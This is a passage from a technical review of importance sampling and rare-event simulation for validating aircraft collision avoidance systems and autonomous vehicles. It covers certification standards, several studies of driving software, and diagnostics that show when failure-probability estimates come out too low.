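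Katz and colleagues explain how simulation results inform the technical standards, which RTCA writes in the United States and EUROCAE writes in Europe. During development, a system's designers regularly present simulated risk ratios and alert rates to committees of regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and controllers. Other groups often run their own evaluations, which the committees also discuss. Once the members agree, RTCA and EUROCAE publish the *Minimum Operational Performance Standards*.

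These standards contain the avoidance logic itself, as pseudocode for TCAS and as program code for ACAS X. The risk ratio therefore describes the logic in the standard, and manufacturers must show that their equipment complies with it. The FAA and its European counterpart then issue orders that tell manufacturers how to implement the standard, and they approve installation on each aircraft type. ICAO publishes matching requirements for its member states.

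As of October 2025, the US standards were DO-185B for TCAS and DO-385A for ACAS Xa, and the FAA had issued orders for both. Katz and colleagues expect that systems containing neural networks will need new certification processes.

A low risk ratio is necessary but not sufficient for acceptance. A system could lower the ratio by issuing advisories at the slightest sign of danger, but pilots would soon stop trusting them. The committees therefore also look at how often the system alerts in harmless encounters, reverses its own advisories or tells an aircraft to cross the other's altitude.

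Even when the ratio is low, an accident does not necessarily mean that the system malfunctioned. In January 2025, a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., although TCAS had performed as intended. Katz and colleagues see the accident as a reason to extend collision avoidance to helicopters. ACAS Xr is the version planned for them.

### What flight tests add

The 279 scripted flight-test encounters for ACAS Xa served to check and update the simulation tools, find faults in the system and learn what pilots thought of the alerts. They were not meant to measure a risk ratio.

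A few hundred flights can check the simulator well. If advisories in flight always come three seconds later than in the simulator, the delay will be apparent within the first dozen encounters. Correcting it in the simulator then makes millions of simulated encounters more accurate, including dangerous ones that no test pilot should fly. Bayesian safety validation could use flights in the same way. Its developers suggest flying some of the safe approaches and comparing the runway detector's output in flight with its output in simulation.

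Airline pilots flew with ACAS Xa across the United States for nine months to see how it behaves in everyday traffic, which scripted flights cannot show. The evaluation led to changes in the software that tracks other aircraft and in the traffic alerts, which warn of a nearby aircraft without telling the pilot what to do. An earlier programme for TCAS had found problems with surveillance and led to an increase in the altitude below which the system does not issue certain alerts.

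Monitoring continues once a system is in service. Whenever TCAS or ACAS X issues an advisory to climb, descend or turn, it broadcasts a record of the advisory and the intruder. Regulators and researchers collect these records, together with the tracks of nearby aircraft, mainly to find faults and unnecessary alerts. The same data also show how pilots respond and which encounters occur, and both belong in the nominal distribution of the next risk study.

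## Applying the method to road vehicles

A tester of an aircraft collision avoidance system can start from an existing encounter model. Road traffic has no agreed equivalent, so most studies of driving software build their own nominal distribution. Road traffic is also a larger problem, since a typical aircraft encounter involves two aircraft for about a minute, while a car on a highway may meet hundreds of vehicles in an hour, all reacting to one another. Driving software also changes often. Tuning ACAS X took 15 months, whereas Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, want tests that can compare versions as fast as they are developed, perhaps daily.

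Crashes are rare on the road too. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, use US figures for 2013 to calculate one police-reported crash per 530,000 miles and one fatal crash per 99 million miles. Researchers have reported speed-ups by factors from 2 to more than 100,000, but some of these figures count simulation runs saved, while others count miles or hours of driving.

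### Cruise control and cut-ins

In 2006, Gietelink and colleagues tested an adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows behind a slower car. Two cars start 40 metres apart, both at 30 metres per second, and the front car's acceleration is the only disturbance. Its nominal distribution is normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5 metres per second squared, which roughly matched field test results. A run counts as unsafe if the *time to collision*, the gap divided by the closing speed, falls below 6 seconds. This happens in 3.63% of runs.

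The method makes 2,391 plain Monte Carlo runs, builds its proposal from the unsafe ones by kernel density estimation, and then makes 128 to 419 more runs. Gietelink and colleagues report that it needs 8.2 times fewer runs than a standard formula prescribes. But the formula allows for the worst case, so plain Monte Carlo also needs far fewer runs than the formula prescribes. Judging by the variances in the paper, plain Monte Carlo would need only 4 to 16% more runs than the new method for the same precision. Importance sampling helped little here because the event is common and most of the runs came from the plain first round.

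Zhao and colleagues based their nominal distribution on driving data from Ann Arbor, Michigan, where camera-equipped cars had recorded 403,581 lane changes by other vehicles. In about 174,000 of these, the vehicle moving in was slower than the car behind it. Zhao and colleagues described each such cut-in by the speed of the vehicle moving in, the gap and the time to collision. They fitted a Pareto distribution to the reciprocal of the gap and an exponential distribution to the reciprocal of the time to collision, so the dangerous cut-ins lie in the tails.

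The proposal used exponential distributions for both reciprocals, fitted by the cross-entropy method separately for low, medium and high speeds. The system under test was a simplified model of cruise control with automatic emergency braking, based on a 2011 Volvo.

They first estimated the probability of a conflict, in which the automated car comes too close to the other vehicle. Getting within 20% of the true value at 80% confidence took 5,900 cut-ins with plain Monte Carlo and 364 with importance sampling, a factor of 16. The paper reports a factor of 2,770 because it compares miles. A driver meets such a cut-in once every 7.64 miles, so 5,900 of them take about 45,000 miles of ordinary driving, while the 364 simulated cut-ins cover 16.4 miles. Most of the reported gain therefore comes from skipping the driving between cut-ins, which plain Monte Carlo can also skip. The corresponding ratios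 of miles are 11,700 for crashes and 18,600 for injuries.

The proposal's exponential distribution has a thinner tail than the nominal Pareto distribution, so extremely small gaps can be rarer under the proposal. A crash after such a gap would get a very large weight. Excluding gaps below 0.1 metres limits the problem but does not remove it.

### Learning how other drivers behave

In the cut-in model, the other vehicle keeps a constant speed once the run has started. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) describes tests in which the system under test was surrounded by five cars that react to traffic, on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California. One version of the driving software used camera images, which the simulator had to generate.

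O'Kelly and colleagues modeled the other drivers with several neural networks trained to imitate recorded highway traffic. They fitted a normal distribution to the 404 parameters in the last layer of these networks, so that each draw gives the surrounding cars a slightly different style of driving. They themselves chose the distributions of the starting positions, headings and speeds.

The cross-entropy method shifts the average driving style and the distribution of starting conditions. It does not change the distribution of drivers' moment-to-moment choices given their style, so the probabilities of those choices cancel from the importance weight. To keep the drivers realistic and the importance weights stable, the method can move the mean of each network parameter by at most 0.01.

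A failure here means that the time to collision falls below a very short threshold, so near misses count. With a threshold of 0.14 seconds and 100,000 runs, importance sampling estimated the failure probability at 19.8 in a million with a standard error of 8.9 in a million, while plain Monte Carlo had a standard error of 14.1 in a million. One run from the proposal therefore gave about as much precision as 2.5 plain runs. Depending on the threshold and settings, the variance fell by a factor of 2 to 16. The paper also reports a speed-up of 10 to 300 times per processor over real-world testing, but part of this comes from the simulator running faster than real time.

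At a threshold of 0.19 seconds, the estimate was 108 in 100,000, compared with 133 in 100,000 from 1.3 million plain runs. The difference is 2.5 standard errors, so the proposal may have missed some dangerous situations. O'Kelly and colleagues defined failure by the time to collision, measured from the centre of the car. This measure gives lower values for sideswipes than for front or rear collisions, so sideswipes were frequent among the most extreme failures.

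Norden and colleagues used the same kind of driver model to test OpenPilot, Comma AI's commercial driver-assistance system. Their nominal distribution also varies the weather. They first use a splitting method, similar to subset simulation, to collect a varied set of failures. They then train a normalizing flow on these failures and use it as the proposal. For the same precision, plain Monte Carlo would need about 100 times as many runs as splitting and importance sampling combined.

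In about one simulation in 10,000, OpenPilot crashed or came within 0.1 seconds of a collision. Each simulation covers up to 10 seconds of driving at about 20 metres per second, so Norden and colleagues convert this rate to one such event per 1,250 miles. The conversion treats all driving as if it resembled the simulated highway, with five other cars nearby. The simulator also had no radar model. Most cars with OpenPilot have radar, which might have prevented some of the crashes.

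Most failures involved direct sunlight or heavy rain. In one crash, the camera software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead, but the planning software took too little account of this and accelerated into that car. Testing the two parts separately would not have revealed this failure.

### Changing one car at a time

A traffic simulation contains far more random choices than a proposal can safely change. In the forty-step example, widening every push made importance sampling worse than plain Monte Carlo, because every step added a factor to the weight. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, avoid this by changing only a few choices. They point out that crashes involving only one or two vehicles accounted for about 91.5% of fatal injuries in US traffic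 crashes in 2018.

In the simulation, each surrounding car makes one of 33 manoeuvres every second: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 accelerations. The nominal probability of each manoeuvre is how often drivers made it in similar situations in recordings of Michigan highway driving. The recordings cover only dry roads in daylight.

For each possible manoeuvre $x$ in state $s$, the method calculates a *criticality*, the nominal probability $d(x \mid s)$ multiplied by $\hat v(x,s)$, an estimate of the chance that the manoeuvre leads to a crash. The estimate comes from a simple stand-in model of the automated car, because the real software is a black box. If any nearby car has a total criticality above a threshold, the most critical one draws its next manoeuvre from

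$$q(x \mid s) = \varepsilon\, d(x \mid s) + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{d(x \mid s)\,\hat v(x,s)}{\sum_{x'} d(x' \mid s)\,\hat v(x',s)}$$

All the other cars follow the nominal distribution. The second term has the form of the zero-variance proposal, with the stand-in model's estimate in place of the true probability of failure. The first term is a defensive share of the nominal distribution, which limits how much errors in the stand-in model can degrade the importance sampling estimate.

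The method changes about six of the more than 350 manoeuvres that nearby cars make per mile. A test covers 400 metres, so on average its weight has only one or two factors. Feng and colleagues tested two driving models, aiming for a precision of 30%. For the first model, plain Monte Carlo needed 43.9 million tests and their method needed 87,400, a reduction by a factor of about 500. For the second, plain Monte Carlo needed 141 million and their method needed 23,200, a reduction by a factor of about 6,000.

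In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to choose the probability of a dangerous manoeuvre at each moment, instead of fixing the mixture in advance. A training run that ends safely has a reward of zero. A run that ends in a crash has the reward

$$r(\tau) = -\,\frac{p(\tau)}{q_\theta(\tau)}\cdot\frac{p(\tau)}{q_b(\tau)}$$

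where $q_\theta$ is the proposal that the network is learning and $q_b$ is a fixed distribution that generates the training runs. Averaging the reward over runs from $q_b$ cancels one denominator:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_b}[r] = -\int \mathbb{1}\{\tau \text{ fails}\}\,\frac{p(\tau)^2}{q_\theta(\tau)}\,d\tau = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}\big[w(\tau)^2\,\mathbb{1}\{\tau \text{ fails}\}\big]$$

The right-hand side is the negative of the mean square of a run's contribution to the estimate. Since that contribution's mean is always $\mu$, maximising the reward minimises the variance.

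Almost every time step of a drive is harmless and gives the network nothing to learn from, so the method removes these steps from the training data. Less than 1% of all time steps remain. In a simpler task, where the network only had to cause crashes, ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress when the harmless steps were left in.

On simulated highways, sampling from the learned proposal took about 900 to 2,300 times fewer tests than plain Monte Carlo. The same proposal, without retraining, gave a speed-up of about 1,000 times for a second driving model. Such reuse is helpful when software changes often. A new version leaves the nominal distribution of the surrounding traffic unchanged, so the tester can keep the old proposal as long as it still covers every possible failure. The estimate remains unbiased, but its variance may rise sharply if the new version fails in different ways.

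Feng and colleagues then drove a real car on two test tracks while a simulator fed virtual traffic to its driving software, which made the tests safe. They reached the 30% precision target after about 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. By their calculation, plain Monte Carlo would need 25 million and 21 million tests, more than 100,000 times as many. The nominal distribution covers only the movements of other vehicles, so the result does not account for variations in the weather.

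### Making simulated crashes match real ones

Recordings of everyday driving contain very few crashes, so a nominal distribution fitted to them can give the wrong crash rate. Researchers have recently tried to correct this error.

*TeraSim* (2025) presents a traffic simulator that reproduces natural driving and can make crashes more frequent without biasing the estimated crash rate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses this simulator to simulate traffic at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, with a proposal that again mixes nominal behaviour with criticality. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) explains how to calibrate the crashes in the nominal distribution. Simulated drivers make several types of error, each with its own probability, and studies of real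 crashes indicate how much each error contributes to each type of crash. The method adjusts the error probabilities to bring the simulated crash frequencies as close as possible to the real ones. It assumes that the number of crashes caused by an error increases in proportion to the error's probability. This holds only for small changes, so the method repeats the adjustment several times.

Matching the number of crashes does not guarantee that they unfold realistically. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) warns that existing methods may produce drivers who stay aggressive throughout, fail to react in an emergency or move in physically implausible ways. If real drivers would have braked in time, a simulation with such drivers overestimates the failure probability.

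Arief (2025), in *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning*, addresses a different problem, which is that the estimate is too low when the proposal misses some failures. In one method he describes, a neural network learns which inputs cause failure, and the tester deliberately enlarges the predicted failure region. The estimate is then an upper bound on the failure probability, provided that the enlarged region contains all the failures. Arief recommends this method only if an upper bound is sufficient, because the bound becomes loose when there are many variables.

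### Two search algorithms on a commercial truck

Most of the studies above tested research software or simplified driving models. In July 2026, Warner and colleagues published tests of the planning software of a commercial autonomous truck. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in while random errors, drawn from the upper-bound noise model, distort the truck's estimate of its position. Plain Monte Carlo found no collision in 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours. In a comparison, 40.1% of runs using the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula for following other cars, resulted in a collision.

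Warner and colleagues then applied two search algorithms. *Adaptive stress testing* (AST), the reinforcement learning search that Lee and colleagues applied to aircraft collision avoidance, here trains an adversary to choose the position error $a_t$ at each time step. The adversary's reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} \ln p(a_t) & \text{at each step before the end,}\\ 0 & \text{if the run ends in a collision,}\\ -\alpha - c\,d_{\min} & \text{if the run ends without one,}\end{cases}$$

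where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance between the vehicles during the run, and $\alpha$ and $c$ are positive constants. The nominal density enters through the first line. Its sum over a run is the log-probability of the whole sequence of errors, so among sequences that cause a collision, the likeliest has the highest total reward. The penalty in the third line has to be large enough to make a collision worthwhile. In trial runs with $\alpha = 1{,}000$, 72% ended in a collision, with an average log-probability of −2,124. Raising $\alpha$ to 10,000 increased the share to 96%, but the average log-probability fell to −5,360.

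*Diffusion-based failure sampling* (DiFS) learns a distribution of dangerous error sequences. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples by removing the noise in small steps. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw 500 error sequences from the nominal distribution and simulate them.
2. Score each run by the smallest distance between the vehicles, and keep the most dangerous 30%.
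3. Train the diffusion model on the sequences that were kept.
4. Draw new sequences from the model, simulate them and return to step 2.

The nominal distribution affects the procedure through the first training set, where errors that are common in normal operation are also common. The procedure resembles subset simulation but omits the accept-or-reject step that keeps later samples consistent with the nominal distribution. The match between the final sample and the failure distribution therefore depends on how well the diffusion model has learned that distribution.

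Each algorithm had 1,000 training runs before the final evaluation:

| Method | Evaluation runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the errors | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

AST finds collisions much faster, but the collisions it finds require far less likely errors. The difference of about 1,380 in log-probability corresponds to a factor of around $10^{599}$ in probability density. This comparison is rough because each log-probability covers only the time up to the collision, and runs may differ in length. The individual errors need not be extreme. In a run with 1,600 independent normal errors, the log-probability would fall by about the same amount if the errors were typically 1.65 times as large.

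DiFS produced nine collisions. Avoiding four of them would have required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, which the truck cannot do. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner. Another ten runs were near misses, with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds.

They also looked for common patterns in 300 AST collisions using principal component analysis, which describes a large set of sequences by a few main directions of variation. The collisions fell into three groups. A representative error sequence for each group, which they call an "eigenfailure", caused collisions in every scenario they tried. The sequences also revealed a flaw in the search: AST first added unnecessary errors to the right, although only errors to the left help cause the collision.

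### Why these collision rates are not failure probabilities

The collision rates of 94.6% and 3.1% measure how well the two algorithms search for collisions. By the rule of three, 2,000 plain runs without a collision give an upper 95% confidence limit of 0.15% for the failure probability in this scenario. The lower of the two rates, 3.1% for DiFS, is about 20 times that limit.

The two studies by Feng and colleagues report both kinds of number for 400-metre tests:

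| Study | Crashes per test under the proposal | Failure probability per test |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues (2021), second driving model | 4.6% | about 1.6 in 10 million |
| Feng and colleagues (2023), first driving model | 0.32% | about 1.6 in 10 million |

The failure probabilities are almost identical, but the first proposal produced crashes 14 times as often as the second. Without the weights, a tester would wrongly conclude that one vehicle was much more dangerous than the other.

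To estimate the truck's failure probability, a tester would have to compute an importance weight for each collision, which requires the probability density with which the search sampled the errors that led to it. AST can provide this density in principle, because its learning algorithm produces a probability distribution over errors at each step. But AST concentrates on a narrow set of very unlikely errors. More likely collisions, which account for most of the failure probability, would hardly ever appear in the sample, so the estimate would probably be far too low.

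The DiFS collisions are a better starting point, but a diffusion model does not directly provide the density of its samples. One solution is to follow Norden and colleagues by fitting a normalizing flow to the failures and using it as the proposal. Nine collisions are far too few. At a collision rate of 3.1%, collecting 1,000 would take about 32,000 runs, or 17 days and roughly $500 on the single cloud machine assumed in the cost figures. Subset simulation is another option, because the nominal density is known and each run already has a danger score.

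Either method would give the probability of a collision in this cut-in. To get a collision rate per mile, the tester also needs to know how often cut-ins happen, how their gaps and speeds vary, and how the truck performs in other kinds of traffic. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) notes that these frequencies can change even if the road network stays the same, so a vehicle can have a different failure probability in each operating context.

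### Use in industry

*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests automated driving, reports practitioners' views on a method that estimates failure probabilities by subset simulation. The practitioners said that they already used similar techniques in their scenario-based testing, but that the large number of variables was a key limitation.

A company can use subset simulation just to find dangerous scenarios, so its use does not establish that operators or regulators rely on the resulting probabilities when they decide whether a vehicle may drive on public roads. In aviation, standards committees examine simulated risk ratios before they approve a collision avoidance system. For autonomous vehicles, Feng and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of no consensus or standard procedure for testing.

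## Checking whether the estimate can be trusted

In an importance sampling study, the tester computes the estimate and its standard error from the same runs. If those runs miss a whole group of failures, both numbers are too small, even when the nominal distribution is correct.

### A missed failure mode

If both climbs and descents can cause an NMAC in the forty-step example, the upward-shifted proposal gives an estimate of about 3.17 in 100,000, half the true value. With 1,000 runs, the estimated relative error is still 6.7%, so the true value is about 15 standard errors above the estimate.

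The tester cannot detect the mistake from the sample, because the runs and weights would be the same if descents were harmless. The estimator's true standard error is about 67 because of the extremely rare samples that contain a failing descent, but no realistic sample would show an error that large.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that this danger is general. In its example, failure occurs when a standard normal variable is above $\gamma$ or below $-k\gamma$, with $k$ between 0 and 3, and the proposal is centred on $\gamma$. The true relative error grows exponentially with $\gamma$. Yet the estimate from any sample of moderate size is very likely to be close to the probability of exceeding $\gamma$ alone, with a small estimated error. The forty-step example is the case $\gamma = 4$, $k = 1$.

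In experiments on a two-dimensional problem with two main failure regions, the cross-entropy method with a single normal proposal consistently underestimated the failure probability by about 50%, even though its stated relative error was often below 5%. Splitting underestimated it by 30 to 40%. Cross-entropy with a mixture of two normals performed well.

An equal mixture of upward and downward shifts also corrects the forty-step estimate, but the tester must first know that descents can cause failures. The tester can discover this by relaxing the failure condition until plain Monte Carlo works. Sums beyond 12.6 in either direction occur in 4.6% of nominal runs, so 2,000 plain runs would contain about 90 of them, half of them descents. The estimate from the upward proposal would be only about 2.3%, showing that it misses the descents. This check works only if failures have near misses that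 resemble them. A sensor that suddenly loses the intruder may cause a collision without any such near misses.

A tester can also check the estimate against failures from other sources, such as a stress test or an incident report. The importance weight depends only on the trajectory and the two densities, so the tester can compute it for a failure that the proposal never produced. A failing descent has a weight of at least 26 billion under the upward proposal, while the failing climbs in the sample have an average weight of 0.000063. If a known failure's weight divided by the number of runs is larger than the estimate, one such run would more than double the estimate, and the proposal needs another component.

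Repeating the study with new random seeds may not reveal an error in the estimate. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, gives an example with two independent standard normal variables, where failure means that at least one exceeds 6. The cross-entropy method concentrated on failures caused by one variable and underestimated the probability by about half. A second study might concentrate on the other variable and give the same wrong answer, since the two are equally likely to exceed 6. The tester should therefore compare the failures from the two studies as well as the estimates.

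### Effective sample size

The usual measure of how much a weighted sample is worth is its *effective sample size*:

$$n_e = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If the weights were fixed numbers, a weighted average of $N$ independent results would have the same variance as a plain average of $n_e$ results. The number $n_e$ equals $N$ if all the weights are equal and is close to 1 if one weight dominates.

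Owen illustrates this with a software project of ten tasks whose durations are random. The project should take 15 days, and the aim is to estimate how often it takes more than 70. With all ten tasks made four times as long on average, 10,000 runs had an effective sample size of 4.9, and a single run carried 43% of the total weight. Even 4.9 was too high, because the sample lacked the largest weights. Each lengthened task multiplies the mean squared weight by 16/7, which comes to about 3,900 for ten tasks, so 10,000 runs should have an effective size of only 2.6. Owen then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project, and 200,000 runs had an effective size of about 7,470. The estimate was 3.2 in 100,000, with an error of 1.1%.

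For failure probabilities, however, this formula can make a good estimator look bad. When only climbs count as failures in the forty-step example, the upward proposal works well, yet its mean squared weight is $e^{16}$, or about 9 million. In theory, 1,000 runs are then equivalent to 0.0001 of a run. When computed from a sample, the formula always gives at least 1, and typically about 3. These low values are misleading because nearly all the large weights belong to safe runs, which add nothing to the estimate.

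The remedy is to include only the failing runs in both sums. Call the result $n_f$. In the example, $n_f$ is about 180 for 1,000 runs, and the relative standard error follows from it:

$$\frac{\text{standard error}}{\hat\mu} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_f}-\frac{1}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{181}-\frac{1}{1000}} = 6.7\%$$

In plain Monte Carlo, $n_f$ is the number of failures. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) illustrates this with the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 5, which is 2.87 in 10 million. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) credits Owen with the general version of $n_f$, which multiplies each weight by the size of the run's outcome.

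The two formulas differ because they serve different purposes. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) connects the all-run version to the accuracy of importance sampling for every bounded quantity at once, but a tester needs only one quantity. Even for general use, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) argue in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that the formula's derivation relies on too many assumptions to give a reasonable approximation.

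Neither version shows that descents were missed. $n_f$ is about 180 whether or not descents count as failures, because it measures only how evenly the weights are spread over the failures the tester has found. The all-run version is low in both cases, and it stays low even for the mixture that corrects the estimate, because that mixture's mean squared weight is still about 900.

Checking that the weights average to 1 fails for the same reason. With 1,000 runs from the upward proposal, the average is usually around 0.2 or 0.3, even when the code is correct. The tester can check the code with a much smaller shift instead. With a mean push of 0.1, the mean squared weight is only 1.5, and the average of 1,000 weights should be within about 4% of 1. The 49% error from a density that is 1% too high at every step would then be obvious.

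### Why a single study usually comes out too low

Estimates of the failure probability can be correct on average even when most are too low, because a few very high estimates balance them. This can happen when the weights of failing runs are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few very large weights supply much of their total. Most studies then include none of those large weights and underestimate the probability.

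This can happen even when the proposal misses no failure mode. If only climbs fail, doubling the mean push to 1.265 is enough to cause it, because the proposal then seldom produces sums just above the threshold. With 1,000 runs per study, the estimate is too low in about 86% of studies. A typical study gives around 2 in a million, a fifteenth of the true value.

Here $n_f$ is usually between 1 and 2, which is a warning, but the reported standard error is still far too small. Adding two standard errors to a typical estimate gives about 5 in a million, a sixth of the true value. The estimate and its standard error tend to be too low together because both depend on the same missing weights.

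Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that it is not safe to stop sampling once the sample variance falls below a fixed tolerance. For any tolerance, there is a number of runs by which the variance will very probably have fallen below it, however bad the proposal distribution is. The theorem is mainly of conceptual interest, because their upper bound on that number has more than 300 digits for a tolerance of 0.1.

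They suggest looking instead at the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated experiments, and accepting the sample if that share is below, for example, 1%. They also give a counterexample. The proposal draws a whole number from 1 to a very large $M$ with equal probability, while the target distribution puts about half of its probability on $M$ alone. Until the proposal draws $M$, all the weights are equal and the check passes, even though the sample misses about half of the target's probability. The check can fail to detect missed descents in the same way. In the forty-step example with 1,000 runs, the largest weight among the failing runs has a share of about 1%, whether or not descents count as failures.

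### How many runs are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis also give a formula for the sample size that importance sampling needs. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the proposal $q$ from the failure distribution $q^*$, which is the average logarithm of their ratio over real failures:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q^*}\!\left[\ln\frac{q^*(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q^*}\big[\ln w(\tau)\big] - \ln\mu$$

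The required number of runs is roughly $e^D$. With many fewer, the estimate is probably too low. With many more, it is probably close to the truth. For the forty-step example with climbs only, the formula gives:

| Mean push | $D$ | $e^D$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain Monte Carlo) | 10.4 | 32,000 |
| 0.316 | 3.9 | 50 |
| 0.632 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 0.949 | 3.0 | 20 |
| 1.265 | 8.6 | 5,200 |

For plain Monte Carlo, $e^D$ is exactly $1/\mu$, the number of runs that produces one failure on average. So $e^D$ is the minimum number of runs, and a precise estimate takes many times more. The last row shows why 1,000 runs with a mean push of 1.265 usually give an estimate that is too low.

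The theorem also bounds the error. With $e^{D+t}$ runs, the average relative error is at most

$$e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{P\big(\ln(q^*/q) > D + t/2\big)}$$

where the probability is over real failures. The first term alone requires $t$ to be at least 9.2 for an error of 10%, or 43,000 runs with the good proposal. In fact about 450 are enough. Owen notes a similarly large constant in the version for general use, which requires 6.55 trillion times the exponential of the divergence for 95% confidence.

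The second term is small only if the logarithm of the ratio is similar for most failures, which is not the case when the proposal misses a mode. If failing descents are counted too, the logarithm under the upward proposal averages 0.8 for climbs and 34.6 for descents. $D$ is the midpoint, 17.7, which suggests a sample of 47 million. But 47 million runs would almost certainly include no failing descents, so the estimate would still be half the true value. A tester also cannot compute $D$ without knowing the failure distribution, as Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge. They expect estimates of $D$ from the sample to have the same weakness as the sample variance.

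### Bounded relative error

Theorists also judge a method by how its relative error changes as failures become rarer. A method has *bounded relative error* if the relative error of a single run stays below some fixed limit, so the same number of runs is enough however small the failure probability $\mu$ is. A weaker standard, *asymptotic efficiency*, allows the relative error to grow, but more slowly than any power of $1/\mu$.

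Shifting the mean to the most likely failure meets only the weaker standard. In the forty-step example with climbs only, the relative error per run is 2.1 when the threshold is four standard deviations. Raising the threshold to six makes failure a one-in-a-billion event and increases the error to 2.6. With plain Monte Carlo, the same change increases the error from 178 to about 32,000.

Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, show that the error of a mean shift grows as the square root of the distance to failure, measured in standard deviations. They also construct a proposal whose error shrinks as failures become rarer. It follows an exponential distribution in the direction into the failure region and adjusts for the curvature of the boundary. They tested it on a system with 4,000 random inputs and failure probabilities down to $5\times10^{-203}$. The method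 requires the simulator's gradients and a single most likely failure. Li and colleagues warn that the second condition is hard to verify when there are many inputs, and that a shift towards the wrong point can be worse than plain Monte Carlo.

A method can also fail these tests and still work. Suppose descents in the forty-step example cause an NMAC only at sums of −50.6 or less. They account for about one failure in 50 billion, so leaving them out does no harm. But their enormous weights make the true standard error of an estimate from 1,000 runs about 17,000 times the failure probability.

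Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, therefore propose ignoring the variance and judging an estimate by whether it is close to the truth with high probability at a moderate sample size. In one of their tests, a random walk fails if it crosses a threshold within ten steps, so there are ten locally most likely failures, one for each step. A proposal aimed only at the most likely of these gave an estimated failure probability of 9.2 in 100 million, plus or minus 0.5. A proposal covering all ten gave the same estimate with a margin twice as wide.

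In another test, random noise changes how a neural network classifies an image of a handwritten digit. Finding the first 100 local most likely failures took a week, but varying the number used from 1 to 41 made no noticeable difference to the estimate. Bai and colleagues still consider it safer to cover every one where feasible. Their result applies when the missed modes are much less likely than the covered ones, but a tester who has missed a mode does not know how likely it is.

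### Proposals that certify coverage

Arief and colleagues try to guarantee that the proposal misses no part of the failure region. Their method uses *dominating points*, each of which is the most likely failure in its own part of that region. The forty-step example with descents has two dominating points, 40 pushes of 0.632 and 40 pushes of −0.632. Under suitable conditions, a mixture with one shifted distribution for every dominating point is asymptotically efficient. Finding all the dominating points is hard when the system is a black box.

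Their method, Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation, relies on an assumption called *orthogonal monotonicity*. If some combination of inputs causes a failure, then any combination in which every input is at least as extreme must cause one too. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the simulator on a first set of inputs and record which ones fail.
2. For each safe run, mark all less extreme inputs as safe. With two inputs, a safe run at (3, 2) clears the rectangle between (0, 0) and (3, 2).
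3. Train a neural network to predict failures, and adjust its threshold until everything that it classes as safe lies inside the cleared rectangles. The predicted failure region then contains every real failure.
4. Search the predicted region for dominating points until they cover all of it.
5. Sample from the mixture and estimate the probability of the predicted region.

The result is an upper bound on the failure probability, apart from sampling error. A poor neural network makes the bound looser, but it remains valid. In a test on a ten-step random walk, the bounds were at most 2.5 times the true value.

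Arief and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated car that follows another car for 60 seconds while the driver in front makes 15 random changes of speed. Plain Monte Carlo produced no crash in 10,000 runs. Cross-entropy with a single normal proposal gave a stable estimate, but a mixture of 64 normals gave a higher one, which suggests the single normal missed some crashes. The true probability is unknown, so this test cannot show how tight the new bounds are.

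The guarantee depends on the monotonicity assumption. Arief and colleagues checked it for the car by plotting five of the 15 inputs in pairs, and they describe the problem as close to monotone. The forty-step example is monotone if only climbs count as failures. If descents count as well, raising the pushes can turn a failing descent into a safe encounter, so the tester would have to know about both directions and treat them separately. With a real avoidance system, the assumption may fail even among climbs, because a steeper climb can trigger an earlier advisory that prevents the collision.

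The bound becomes loose when there are many inputs, because a safe run rules out failure only in encounters that are less extreme in every input. For two random encounters with 40 pushes each, the chance that every push in the second is smaller than the corresponding push in the first is about one in a trillion.

### A confidence limit for weighted runs

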